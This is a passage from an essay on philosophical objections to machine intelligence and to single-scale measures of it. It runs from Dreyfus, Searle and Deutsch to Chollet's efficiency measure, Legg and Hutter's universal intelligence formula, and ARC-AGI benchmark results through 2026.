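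Dreyfus kept this exception in his later work. In the preface to *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972), the computer scientist Anthony Oettinger quotes Dreyfus as saying that in principle one could construct "an artificial embodied agent" from components sufficiently like those of a human being. By then Dreyfus was placing more weight on the body. He argued that people perceive a meaningful situation from the start, because their bodies are used to coping with the world, rather than first collecting isolated facts and then working out which are relevant.

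In the meantime, he recommended that people and digital computers work together. In 1965 he wrote that a chess player who could ask a computer to count out the consequences of promising moves would be formidable. He was proved right in 2005, when two American amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament for such teams against a field that included grandmasters with their own computers.

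Dreyfus also conceded a point that is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If physical equations describe everything the brain does, a digital computer with enough time and memory could solve them and so simulate the brain. He considered this irrelevant in practice, because nobody knew the equations and solving them for even the simplest reaction would take far too long. But a simulated brain would presumably behave like a real one, and so could solve riddles and translate sentences. His arguments therefore cannot establish a limit in principle on what digital computers can do. At most they apply to programs that work with explicit facts and rules. The remaining obstacle to simulation is the time it would take, which depends partly on computer speed, and that is a matter of degree.

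### Do neural networks refute him?

Computers can now do most of the tasks that Dreyfus listed under Areas II and IV. His scheme failed most clearly on chess. Deep Blue won mainly by searching faster. It had no ability resembling fringe consciousness, and it was not the entirely different sort of computer that he had said significant progress would require. Dreyfus wrote that only experiments could show how far faster machines and clever heuristics would go, but he expected progress from them to stop much sooner.

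Area II is harder to judge. Language models translate well between widely used languages, solve many riddles and normally interpret the "pen" that holds Little John's box as a playpen. Image-recognition systems can identify faces and objects from many angles and in poor light. Almost all of these systems are neural networks that learn from examples, which is very different from Newell and Simon's methods.

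On one reading, language models refute Dreyfus. They run on digital processors, and each step is an exact operation on definite numbers. Dreyfus had said that the digital computer "by definition lacks this ambiguity tolerance", and that no digital computer would reach the milestones in Area II, though "non-digital automata" might. Language models also lack bodies, needs and a sense of dissatisfaction, which he thought people use to work out what is relevant to a problem. Yet they do many of the things for which he considered these necessary.

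On the other reading, neural networks are the exception Dreyfus allowed for. He quoted Claude Shannon, who suspected that language translation and pattern recognition would need a computer whose single components "do not carry out simple, easily described functions". Shannon wanted it to operate naturally in terms of "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". A language model fits this description well, and the digital processor running it is in effect simulating a different kind of machine. The model represents "pen" as a long list of numbers and repeatedly adjusts them by mixing in information from the surrounding words. After many rounds, the numbers depend on the toy box and the little boy. The model does not search a list of facts about the sizes of boxes, and no programmer has given it a rule about pens.

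Bar-Hillel had allowed for the same exception. Dreyfus quoted him as saying machines would never consistently produce high-quality translations unless their programs enabled them to learn "in a sophisticated sense of this word". Bar-Hillel's claim that no imaginable program could interpret "pen" was too strong, but he was right that machines would need to learn. Weaver's idea of using the surrounding words also worked once computers had learned from an enormous amount of other text.

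*Dreyfus on the “Fringe”*, a later article about the 1965 paper, supports the more generous reading by describing his target as optimism about conventional methods. In a 1988 essay, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart contrasted two schools of AI, one that relied on logic and symbols and another that used statistics and took the brain as its model. The brothers were much more sympathetic to the second school, but they doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared much of the brain's structure and perhaps human needs and a human body.

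The first reading is closer to Dreyfus's prediction, and the second is closer to his reason for it. He said that digital computers would fail in Area II, and they have not. His reason was that explicit facts and rules would be inadequate, which has proved largely correct for language and vision. But we should not use his exception for computers "of an entirely different sort" to defend the prediction, because if any successful program can count as one, no success could ever have proved him wrong.

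Area II also includes "all our everyday activities in indeterminate situations", which machines are much further from mastering. No robot can reliably cook and clean in any home it enters. This may support Dreyfus's emphasis on the body, or the reason may only be that machines have far less recorded experience of housework to learn from than text.

Neural networks also cast doubt on the divisions between Dreyfus's areas. Similar learning methods have worked for Go, which he put in Area IV, and for images and translation, which he put in Area II. Success with images in 2012 was therefore useful evidence about translation, unlike success with mechanical dictionaries in 1954. The task matters less here than Dreyfus supposed, because the systems that eventually translated well have little in common with a dictionary program and a great deal in common with a network that recognises dogs.

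## Weizenbaum, Searle and Deutsch on differences in kind

Dreyfus expected digital computers to fail at particular tasks, so a program that did those tasks could prove him wrong. Joseph Weizenbaum, John Searle and David Deutsch also believed that people and existing computer programs differ in kind, but success at chess or translation would not refute their arguments. The three disagreed about what the programs lack, and their arguments have different implications for forecasts.

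### An alien intelligence

In the mid-1960s Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It picked out key words in what a user typed and turned them into questions. If someone typed "I am unhappy", it might ask how long they had been unhappy. It had no information about unhappiness, but some users confided in it, and several psychiatrists thought it could be developed into a real treatment. Both reactions disturbed Weizenbaum.

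In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that intelligence has no meaning without a frame of reference, an area of thought and action in which to judge it. We can ask which of two people is the better chess player or the better nurse, but it makes little sense to ask whether the best chess player is more intelligent than the best nurse. He thought IQ tests had done harm by encouraging people to measure intelligence on a single scale.

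Armer could have accepted all of this. As with his many axes, forecasters still have to decide which frames count toward human level. But Weizenbaum also wrote that computers and men "are not species of the same genus", a line included in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Joseph Weizenbaum*, and he held that some human knowledge is beyond a computer's reach. *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (Front Porch Republic, 2025) quotes a passage in which he says there are "some things humans know by virtue of having a human body", and that putting them into symbols always loses information that matters for some human purposes. People learn other things only because other people have treated them as human. He thought a computer's intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns because its body and upbringing are different.

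Weizenbaum did not set an upper limit on machine intelligence, though McCarthy at first thought he had. McCarthy reviewed the book under the title "An Unreasonable Book", and a draft of the review listed among the book's main points that computers cannot reason as powerfully as humans. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) quoted page 210 of his book, where he had written that he saw "no way to put a bound on" the degree of intelligence a computer could in principle attain. He also denied saying that researchers should give up on problems they had not solved in twenty years. In the book, he warns against concluding from present ignorance that computers can never do something.

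Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, condensed the book into an informal argument. The first premise is that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because language cannot describe some aspects of human experience. The conclusion is that it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding and empathy. Only the second premise concerns what machines can do. The conclusion depends heavily on the word "fully", because a counsellor who has never lost a child may still help a parent who has, without fully understanding them.

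In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) rejected the claim about understanding. He pointed out that deaf-blind people develop views of the world "surprisingly similar" to everyone else's. This is good evidence that a mind can reach ordinary understanding with much less sensory information than most of us receive. It is weaker evidence about computers, because deaf-blind people have human bodies and grow up among people who treat them as human, the two sources of knowledge Weizenbaum had named.

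Language models test Weizenbaum's view more directly. They have no body or childhood, but they have learned from an enormous amount of writing by people who had both, and they can describe grief in terms that grieving people recognise. He could reply that they still do not know what grief is like, and nothing they write would prove him wrong.

A machine that lacks some human knowledge does not necessarily perform worse, however. A midwife learns by touch to tell which way round a baby is lying, and no textbook conveys everything her hands feel. But an ultrasound scan shows the baby's position more reliably, using information she never had. We have to find out task by task whether a machine's different information makes it better or worse than a person.

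Weizenbaum's argument therefore rules out a date only for machines that know human affairs as humans do. It does not affect a forecast of when patients will rate a program's comfort as highly as nurses', but it is a better objection to Simon and Newell, who had expected machines to handle the whole range of problems to which people apply their minds. In The New York Review of Books in October 1983, Weizenbaum called that ambition as absurd as it had been 25 years earlier.

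Weizenbaum's main concern was what computers should do. He opposed machine psychotherapy even if it "cured" people, and compared it to lobotomy, which cures some disorders but does terrible harm. He feared that patients would come to see themselves as objects. McCarthy answered that lobotomy does not cure people if it destroys part of their personality. He added that he had no therapy program to defend, because such work was premature until researchers understood mental processes better. In 2025 researchers at Dartmouth College reported a trial in which people with depression or anxiety who used a chatbot improved more than those on a waiting list. This is some evidence that machine therapy can relieve symptoms, but it does not show whether patients would come to see themselves as objects, as Weizenbaum feared.

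Moral objections like Weizenbaum's can also affect when forecasts come true. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* describes his distinction between deciding, which a programmer can reduce to calculation, and choosing, which takes judgement. A society that kept important choices for people might go decades without using machines that were able to make those choices. Someone could then correctly forecast what machines will be able to do and still be wrong about what they will actually do.

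### The Chinese room

Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought computers lacked something more basic than knowledge of human affairs. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980), he distinguished weak AI, which uses computers as tools for studying the mind, from strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. He objected only to strong AI.

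His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant. It arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Most people would answer no if asked whether he ate it, although the story does not mention this. Schank's program could give the same answer because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

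Searle then imagined doing the program's work himself:

1. He sits in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, and Chinese characters are meaningless squiggles to him.
2. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes.
3. They give him a third batch, with more English rules for choosing which symbols to hand back.
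4. Without telling him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers and the English rules a program.
5. He becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's.

Searle has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, but he still understands no Chinese. He concluded that running a program, however good, is never enough for understanding. A computer handles symbols by their form, so it has "a syntax but no semantics". It lacks intentionality, the feature of beliefs and desires that makes them about something.

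Several critics told Searle that understanding comes in degrees. He agreed, saying that he understood stories in English, to a lesser degree in French, even less in German, and not at all in Chinese. But he said the computer had no understanding at all, rather than a partial understanding like his of German.

The difference between no understanding and very little matters a great deal to a forecaster. A program with a thousandth of a person's understanding could catch up by repeated doubling, but a program with none would stay at zero however often it doubled. The gap G in t = ln G / ln r would then be undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

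### McCarthy's thermostat

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, argued that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs, intentions and wants to even very simple machines, as long as we do so conservatively. In his view, a thermostat can have three beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is all right. It has no beliefs about its beliefs, which a program would need to work out what it does not know. McCarthy preferred to consider mental qualities one at a time, because a definition of mind that included most human qualities would exclude every existing machine and end the inquiry.

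He conceded that nobody needs to talk about beliefs to understand a thermostat. He wanted to include thermostats among the things that have beliefs for the same reason that mathematicians include zero and one among the numbers, although nobody needs a number system to count a single thing. We ascribe beliefs to people because it helps us predict what they will do, and he thought the same reason applied to machines.

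This is the clearest statement from the period that belief is a matter of degree, and Searle quoted it as an example of what was wrong with AI. He said that the study of the mind starts from facts like people having beliefs and thermostats not having them, and that a theory that denies this is false. He admitted that he was asserting this without argument, but he warned that if thermostats and light switches have beliefs, then minds are everywhere, and AI can no longer explain what distinguishes a mind from a liver.

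McCarthy could answer that the distinction lies in which beliefs a system has and what it can do with them. His approach is more useful to an engineer, but it concerns when it is helpful to say that a system has beliefs. Searle wanted to know whether saying so is literally true.

Even if McCarthy was right that a thermostat has three beliefs, his example does not help anyone predict when AI will reach a given level. It suggests a scale based on the number of beliefs, but an airline's booking computer might then have ten million, one for each reservation, and score higher than most people. A better scale would have to weigh different kinds of belief, and McCarthy did not offer one.

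### The replies to Searle

According to the systems reply, the man in the room does not understand Chinese, but the whole system does, which includes the man, the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the calculations in his head. The system would then be entirely inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. If Searle's opponents say that a separate subsystem in the man understands it, their only evidence is that subsystem's correct answers, and the dispute is over whether correct answers are enough. Searle added that by that standard a stomach might also count as understanding, since we can describe it as processing information.

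Searle's comparison with the stomach is weak because a stomach cannot answer questions about a restaurant. In his main answer, he inferred that because the man does not understand Chinese, nothing inside him does, but a part can have a property that the whole lacks. The thought experiment is also hard to imagine at a realistic scale. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, performs roughly 350 billion arithmetic operations for each word or piece of a word it produces. At one operation a second, the man would need about 11,000 years to produce one. We have little reason to trust our intuitions about what such a process would understand. Still, doubting the intuition that the system does not understand Chinese is not an argument that it does, and Searle was right that his critics had not supplied one.

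Supporters of the robot reply suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols would be connected to the world. Searle answered that they were conceding that handling symbols is not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he does not know this, and the symbols still mean nothing to him.

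A third proposal was to simulate every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain, which Dreyfus had conceded a powerful enough computer could do in principle. Searle imagined a man opening and closing valves in a set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He thought neither the man nor the pipes would understand anything, because the simulation copies the pattern of the brain's activity but not the brain's power to produce understanding. He compared it to a simulated storm, which leaves nobody wet. But a simulated calculation gives a real answer, and his examples don't show whether understanding is more like a storm or a calculation.

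### Understanding and performance

Searle stipulated that the man in the room gives perfect answers, and he accepted that a robot might behave just like a person without understanding anything. His argument therefore sets no limit on what programs can do. Someone could accept all of it and still expect that by next year a computer will fool interrogators, translate a novel and do any job that a person can do, because these are all forecasts of performance.

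Searle did not rule out thinking machines. He called the brain a machine and thought an artificial device might understand if it had the same causal powers. But he did not know which powers these were, so he could not estimate when anyone would build such a device.

Searle's argument does apply to forecasts that infer minds from computing power. Reviewing Ray Kurzweil's forecasts in The New York Review of Books in 1999, Searle asked why an increase in computing power should automatically produce an increase in intelligence. If Kurzweil meant performance, the question is empirical, and faster computers have since helped improve performance a great deal. But faster processors would not show that computers understand anything, if understanding is what he meant.

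The philosopher William Rapaport, who had asked Simon about his chess prediction, defended the possibility of AI in a draft called *Will AI Succeed?* He argued that only a logical or mathematical proof could show that some part of cognition is not computable, and that no such proof has won general acceptance. He concluded that there is no logical reason to think machines will not match human intelligence "eventually". This conclusion gives no date, and it is compatible with Searle's view if matching human intelligence means matching human performance.

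Some recent critics of language models have used a similar argument to draw conclusions about performance. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages on it, without ever having seen anything the messages are about. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus would have nothing useful to offer an islander who asked how to fight off a bear using only sticks. They gave a similar request to GPT-2, a model from 2019, and it answered badly. Later models, including some that had learned only from text, could give sensible advice. This counts against the prediction about the octopus, but not against Searle, who had assumed that the answers would be good.

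Other recent work, by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen, bears on Searle's claim that a computer's symbols do not stand for anything. They appeal to the view that a name refers to someone partly because of its history. A student who has heard only the name "Peano" can ask who Peano was, and the question is about Peano, because the name reached the student through a chain of speakers going back to him. A language model's words come from the same speakers, so its words may refer too. This depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses the words. The argument might show that the symbols in the Chinese room have meaning, but the man inside would still not know what they meant.

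In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model was given no description of the board, but the researchers found a pattern inside it that tracked which pieces were on which squares. When they altered the pattern, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Searle had said that the information in the Chinese room exists only in the eyes of programmers and interpreters. That claim is harder to make about a pattern that guides the model's moves whether or not anyone interprets it. The result strengthens the systems reply, because it identifies something in the system that corresponds to what its symbols are about. Searle could still answer that a man doing the same calculations on paper would not know he was playing Othello.

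### Deutsch's jump to universality

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, holds that the right program would make a machine think as people do, because the laws of physics allow a computer to simulate any physical object, including a brain. But he believes that a system has either a universal ability to create new explanations or none, and that existing programs have none.

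In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch collected cases in which a small improvement suddenly gave a system unlimited reach. For instance, ten digits and a rule about their positions are enough to write any whole number, while Roman numerals need new symbols as the numbers grow. His most important case was the universal computer. With enough memory, it can do any computation that another machine can, as McCarthy had pointed out, while a simple adding machine cannot, however fast it runs.

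Electronic circuits show how abrupt such a jump can be. An AND gate outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. In a circuit built only from these gates, changing an input from 0 to 1 can never change the output from 1 to 0. Such circuits can carry out only four of the 16 possible rules for turning two inputs into one output, 18 of the 256 rules for three inputs, and 166 of the 65,536 rules for four. Adding NOT gates, which turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, makes all of the rules possible.

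Without the NOT gate, the share of problems that the builder could solve fell towards zero as the problems got larger. No score for the circuits would have shown that the builder was missing only one part. The builder could have kept making larger circuits forever without solving the rest.

Deutsch thinks people have made the equivalent jump for explanation, so they can understand anything that anyone can explain. In *Creative blocks*, a 2012 essay in *Aeon*, he wrote that what distinguishes human brains is "qualitatively different from all other functionalities" and that ordinary programming techniques cannot produce it. Programmers can specify in advance what a chess program should do, but nobody can specify a new explanation without already having it. He wrote that expecting more of the same work to produce a thinking machine is like expecting skyscrapers to fly if we build them tall enough.

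He also claimed that the attempt to build such a machine had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. A reader in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, an online discussion of the essay, objected that probabilistic models, including some neural networks, were an important advance. The gate example suggests that the reader may have been right. A builder who has AND and OR gates will still use them after finding the NOT gate, so making them was progress, even if no test of the circuits would have revealed it. Deutsch's argument supports the claim that partial successes do not show that the goal is near, but it does not show that they are useless.

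A more serious objection is that explaining seems to come in degrees. Some people explain things much better than others, children improve gradually, and a language model may explain photosynthesis well and a new experimental result badly. Deutsch can reply that two universal computers also differ enormously in speed, memory and stored programs, but could compute the same things with unlimited resources. On this view, a physicist and a five-year-old differ in what they know and how fast they work.

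This is a coherent reply, but universality is much better understood in computing than in explanation. Turing defined computation precisely and proved that a universal machine exists. Nobody has a comparable definition of explanation, or a proof that humans can understand everything that can be explained. People may understand a wide range of things but have limits they have not noticed. If so, a machine's range could grow to match ours without any jump.

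Even if Deutsch is right, a universal explainer could be slow and ignorant, as a newborn child is. Forecasters would have to estimate both when someone will find the missing idea and how long the machine will then take to become useful. But a system that is not universal might still do most paid work, since few jobs require a fundamentally new explanation.

Deutsch's view leaves the date of the breakthrough very uncertain. He thought it plausible that a single idea was missing, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. If the chance of finding it is 1 per cent every year, there is a 5 per cent chance that it will arrive within about five years, an even chance that it will take more than 69, and a 5 per cent chance that it will take more than 298. This is not far from McCarthy's range of five to 500 years. If the yearly chance is constant and known, decades without success do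 not shorten the expected wait, and neither does a rising score on a test that the missing idea would not affect.

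## Objections to a single scale, tested on recent models

Deutsch thought a test score could rise for decades without bringing a thinking machine closer. Other critics, including the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, agree that intelligence comes in degrees but doubt that success at particular tasks measures it. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) blamed overconfident forecasts on four fallacies, the first of which is that "narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence".

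Narrow intelligence here means skill at one kind of task, such as chess, and general intelligence means the ability to handle the wide range of tasks that people do. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, summarises the fallacy as the idea that progress in one domain is ultimately progress toward general AI. Mitchell's examples were Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3, which people had hailed as steps toward general AI. She cited Dreyfus on the first-step fallacy and agreed with him that common sense was the obstacle people kept failing to expect.

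Mitchell challenged the assumption that a single dimension is enough to describe intelligence. Her objection is weaker than the claim that people and machines differ in kind. She reported that researchers still disagreed about whether larger networks and more training data would produce understanding, or whether something more fundamental was missing.

Two other fallacies Mitchell identified help explain why people make this assumption. One is the belief, which Michie had also questioned, that what is hard for us is hard for machines. Researchers at Google DeepMind had called Go one of the most challenging domains. Mitchell cited the psychologist Gary Marcus, who pointed out that charades is much harder for a machine than Go because it requires acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking.

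The other is the "wishful mnemonic", a term the computer scientist Drew McDermott coined in 1976 for naming part of a program after the ability it is supposed to have. McDermott advised a programmer who had called a routine "UNDERSTAND" to rename it "G0034" and see whether it still seemed to understand anything. Mitchell extended his point to benchmarks, the standard sets of problems researchers use to compare AI systems. When programs beat the human score on a reading comprehension benchmark, headlines said that computers read better than people. But many such programs had learned statistical shortcuts that worked on the test and failed elsewhere.

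Of her examples, Deep Blue led to little beyond chess, but GPT-3's successors can do a much wider range of tasks than it could. They are networks of the same general type, with more computation and further training. GPT-3 therefore seems to have been a step toward more general systems, though no one could have established this from its 2020 scores.

### Skill that data can buy

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, explained why a high score can be good evidence of intelligence in a person but poor evidence in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, probably by using a general ability that is useful for other things too. A chess program may not have that ability, because its programmers can supply the skill directly.

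Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that developers can "buy" skill in two ways, by building in knowledge or by adding training data. His simplest example is a program that keeps a table of situations and good responses. Given a new situation, it finds the most similar entry and gives that entry's response. With enough entries, it could master any video game for which developers can generate unlimited data, but it would be no better at handling anything unlike its entries.

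He thought the famous game-playing systems of the time were similar. OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, had practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beaten top players. Within days of its public release, non-champion players had found strategies that reliably beat it. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. In simplified form, his measure is the average, over a chosen range of tasks, of

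value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

The terms mean roughly the following:

- Skill is the level of performance that counts as solving the task, and value is how much we care about solving it.
- Generalization difficulty, from 0 to 1, is the share of the solution that the system cannot get from what it started with and the simplest program that did perfectly in training.
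- Priors, also from 0 to 1, are the share of the solution already present in the system before it starts to practise.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives while practising, measured in the same units.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task whose generalization difficulty is 0.6 for both. The first has priors of 0.1 and needs 0.2 of experience, so its ratio is 0.6 / 0.3, or 2. The second has priors of 0.3 and needs 0.9 of experience, which gives 0.6 / 1.2, or 0.5. On this task the first system is four times as intelligent, although a test of skill would show no difference. (The full formula also averages over the different courses of practice a system might go through, and gives no credit for those in which it fails to learn the task.)

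Chollet wrote that general intelligence is "not a binary property which a system either possesses or lacks" but a spectrum. He expected that researchers might gradually build systems that match human intelligence, and perhaps exceed it. He disagrees with earlier forecasters about what to measure. If developers double a program's training data every year, its skill may rise steadily while its learning efficiency stays the same. A forecaster who extrapolates skill will then predict that the program will reach human-level intelligence, even though it will never reach that level on Chollet's scale.

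Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because each of the three quantities in the fraction depends on the length of the shortest program that does a certain job, and no general method can find that length. Chollet offered it as a useful guide for research, not as the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything we mean by the word reduces to it. This seems right, because an experienced doctor who now learns slowly may make better diagnoses than a quick student, and most people would call that intelligence too.

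### Legg and Hutter's universal scale

Twelve years earlier, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had tried to put every possible agent on one scale. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they took the common core of many existing definitions to be the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

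- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions, including a person at a keyboard.
- μ is an environment. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right.
- E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could calculate, at least as probabilities, and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
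- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit needed to describe the environment μ. An environment that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

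Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. We call 10 correct because the rule behind it is simpler, and Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that on average rewards agents for reasoning this way.

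Deep Blue gets a very low score. It would get a high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue would get little reward anywhere else. A crude learner that records which actions have brought rewards would score higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in a huge number of environments. So the formula avoids Mitchell's objection to narrow tests and still gives a single scale.

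It gives an agent full credit for reward earned because its designers told it what to do, while Chollet's measure divides by such built-in knowledge. Chollet also rejected an absolute scale that makes no reference to people, arguing that human intelligence is itself specialised. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest, and they can hardly handle puzzles in four dimensions. He thought a useful test should use only tasks that matter to humans.

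Others object to the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments, but not the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights also depend on the programming language in which we describe the environments. If a change of language adds ten bits to one environment's description and none to another's, the first environment's weight falls by a factor of 1,024 relative to the second's. That could reverse the ranking of two agents with different strengths, though Legg and Hutter expected the difference between reasonable languages to be small. Armer's many dimensions left the forecaster to choose the weights, and here the choice of language partly determines them.

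A forecaster also needs to place people and machines on the scale, but K cannot be computed, only approximated. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that building a practical test from the definition was not straightforward. According to Mitchell, Legg predicted in 2008 that human-level AI would be passed in the mid-2020s. He cannot have derived that date from the formula, since nobody had measured a person or a machine on Υ.

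### Puzzles that nobody can practise

Chollet built a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, in which the same unstated rule, such as filling in every closed shape, turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker then sees a new first grid and has to draw the second exactly, including its size.

The original version had 1,000 unique tasks, and Chollet kept 200 private so that developers could not prepare for them. The tasks require no language or schooling. They assume only what people seem to know from infancy, such as that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, how small numbers work, and basic geometry.

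People find these puzzles easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the private tasks of the first version, and together solved all of them. For the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and at least two solved it. "Human level" therefore means different things in the two versions, because a task that only two people in ten can solve still counts as solvable by humans in the second.

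The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of the private tasks in ARC-AGI-2, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). ARC Prize's *Results* shows that by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 had reached 95 per cent on that version and 98.5 per cent on the original. Similar scores can hide large differences in efficiency, as Chollet would expect. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, compared cost with performance and found that systems with about the same accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. Chollet's own measure of efficiency differs somewhat, because it counts information rather than money.

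*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, March 2026) replaced the static grids with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls and the goal by experimenting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and people could solve every game. The score depends on how many levels a player completes and how many actions it uses. Each action is a piece of experience, so the test measures part of the denominator in Chollet's formula.

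*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every leading AI model scored below 1 per cent when ARC-AGI-3 launched, and that the best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. Two newer models did no better in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18 per cent. In July GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

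Extrapolation would have failed at almost any point in this series. The first three scores suggested no progress. The best score then nearly quadrupled in the 15 days between GPT-5.6 and Opus 5. At that rate it would have reached 100 per cent in another two weeks, but six weeks later it was 62.7 per cent.

### Two scores for one model

GPT-6 Astra had a second score, 99.9 per cent, on the day it launched. The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that controls which tools a model can use and what it retains between moves. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and a model retains only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, these preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense earlier parts of long sessions.

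A person playing under the Standard harness would have to keep a notebook and forget everything else after each move. This handicap can be large. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when OpenAI turned on similar features. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize answered that its official runs leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

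So only the 62.7 per cent can be compared with the 0.50 per cent from March. Nobody knows what Opus 4.6 would have scored with an equivalent memory, and comparing 0.50 with 99.9 per cent would mix improvement in the models with a change in the software around them. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for using the 99.9 per cent score to announce that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI with the breadth of human ability, had arrived.

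But the higher figure is more relevant for comparing Astra with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions on 96 per cent of levels than the median person who completed them. Not everyone finishes every level or does so efficiently, and OpenAI also estimated that the average human tester would score only 48 per cent, so "human level" on this test could mean either 48 or 100 per cent.

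By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7 per cent. These scores do not continue the March series. The list omits the harness, but its GPT-6 score of 99.95 per cent matches the adapter result.

These results count against part of what Chollet wrote in 2019, when he compared the neural networks of the time to his table of stored responses, because a table is little use in a game whose rules are unlike anything in it. Later methods derived from such networks evidently generalise better, as he had allowed they might.

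The ARC-AGI-3 results don't settle how intelligent the models are by Chollet's definition, because the benchmark counts actions but doesn't measure priors. People bring everyday experience to the games, and perhaps some experience of video games. Astra brought its training, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of that was relevant. If it included many similar games, then some of Astra's efficiency came from practice. Chollet had advised against tasks for which developers can generate new data at will, and they can generate puzzle games to train on even when the test games are secret.

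*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the related worry that the ARC tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim that Astra has reached it. The games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of life, and ARC Prize is already considering what its next test should measure.

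### One number for many benchmarks

A single number might still describe today's models well if those that do better on one test nearly always do better on the rest. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes such a number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes its method, which resembles the way examiners compare students who have sat different exams.

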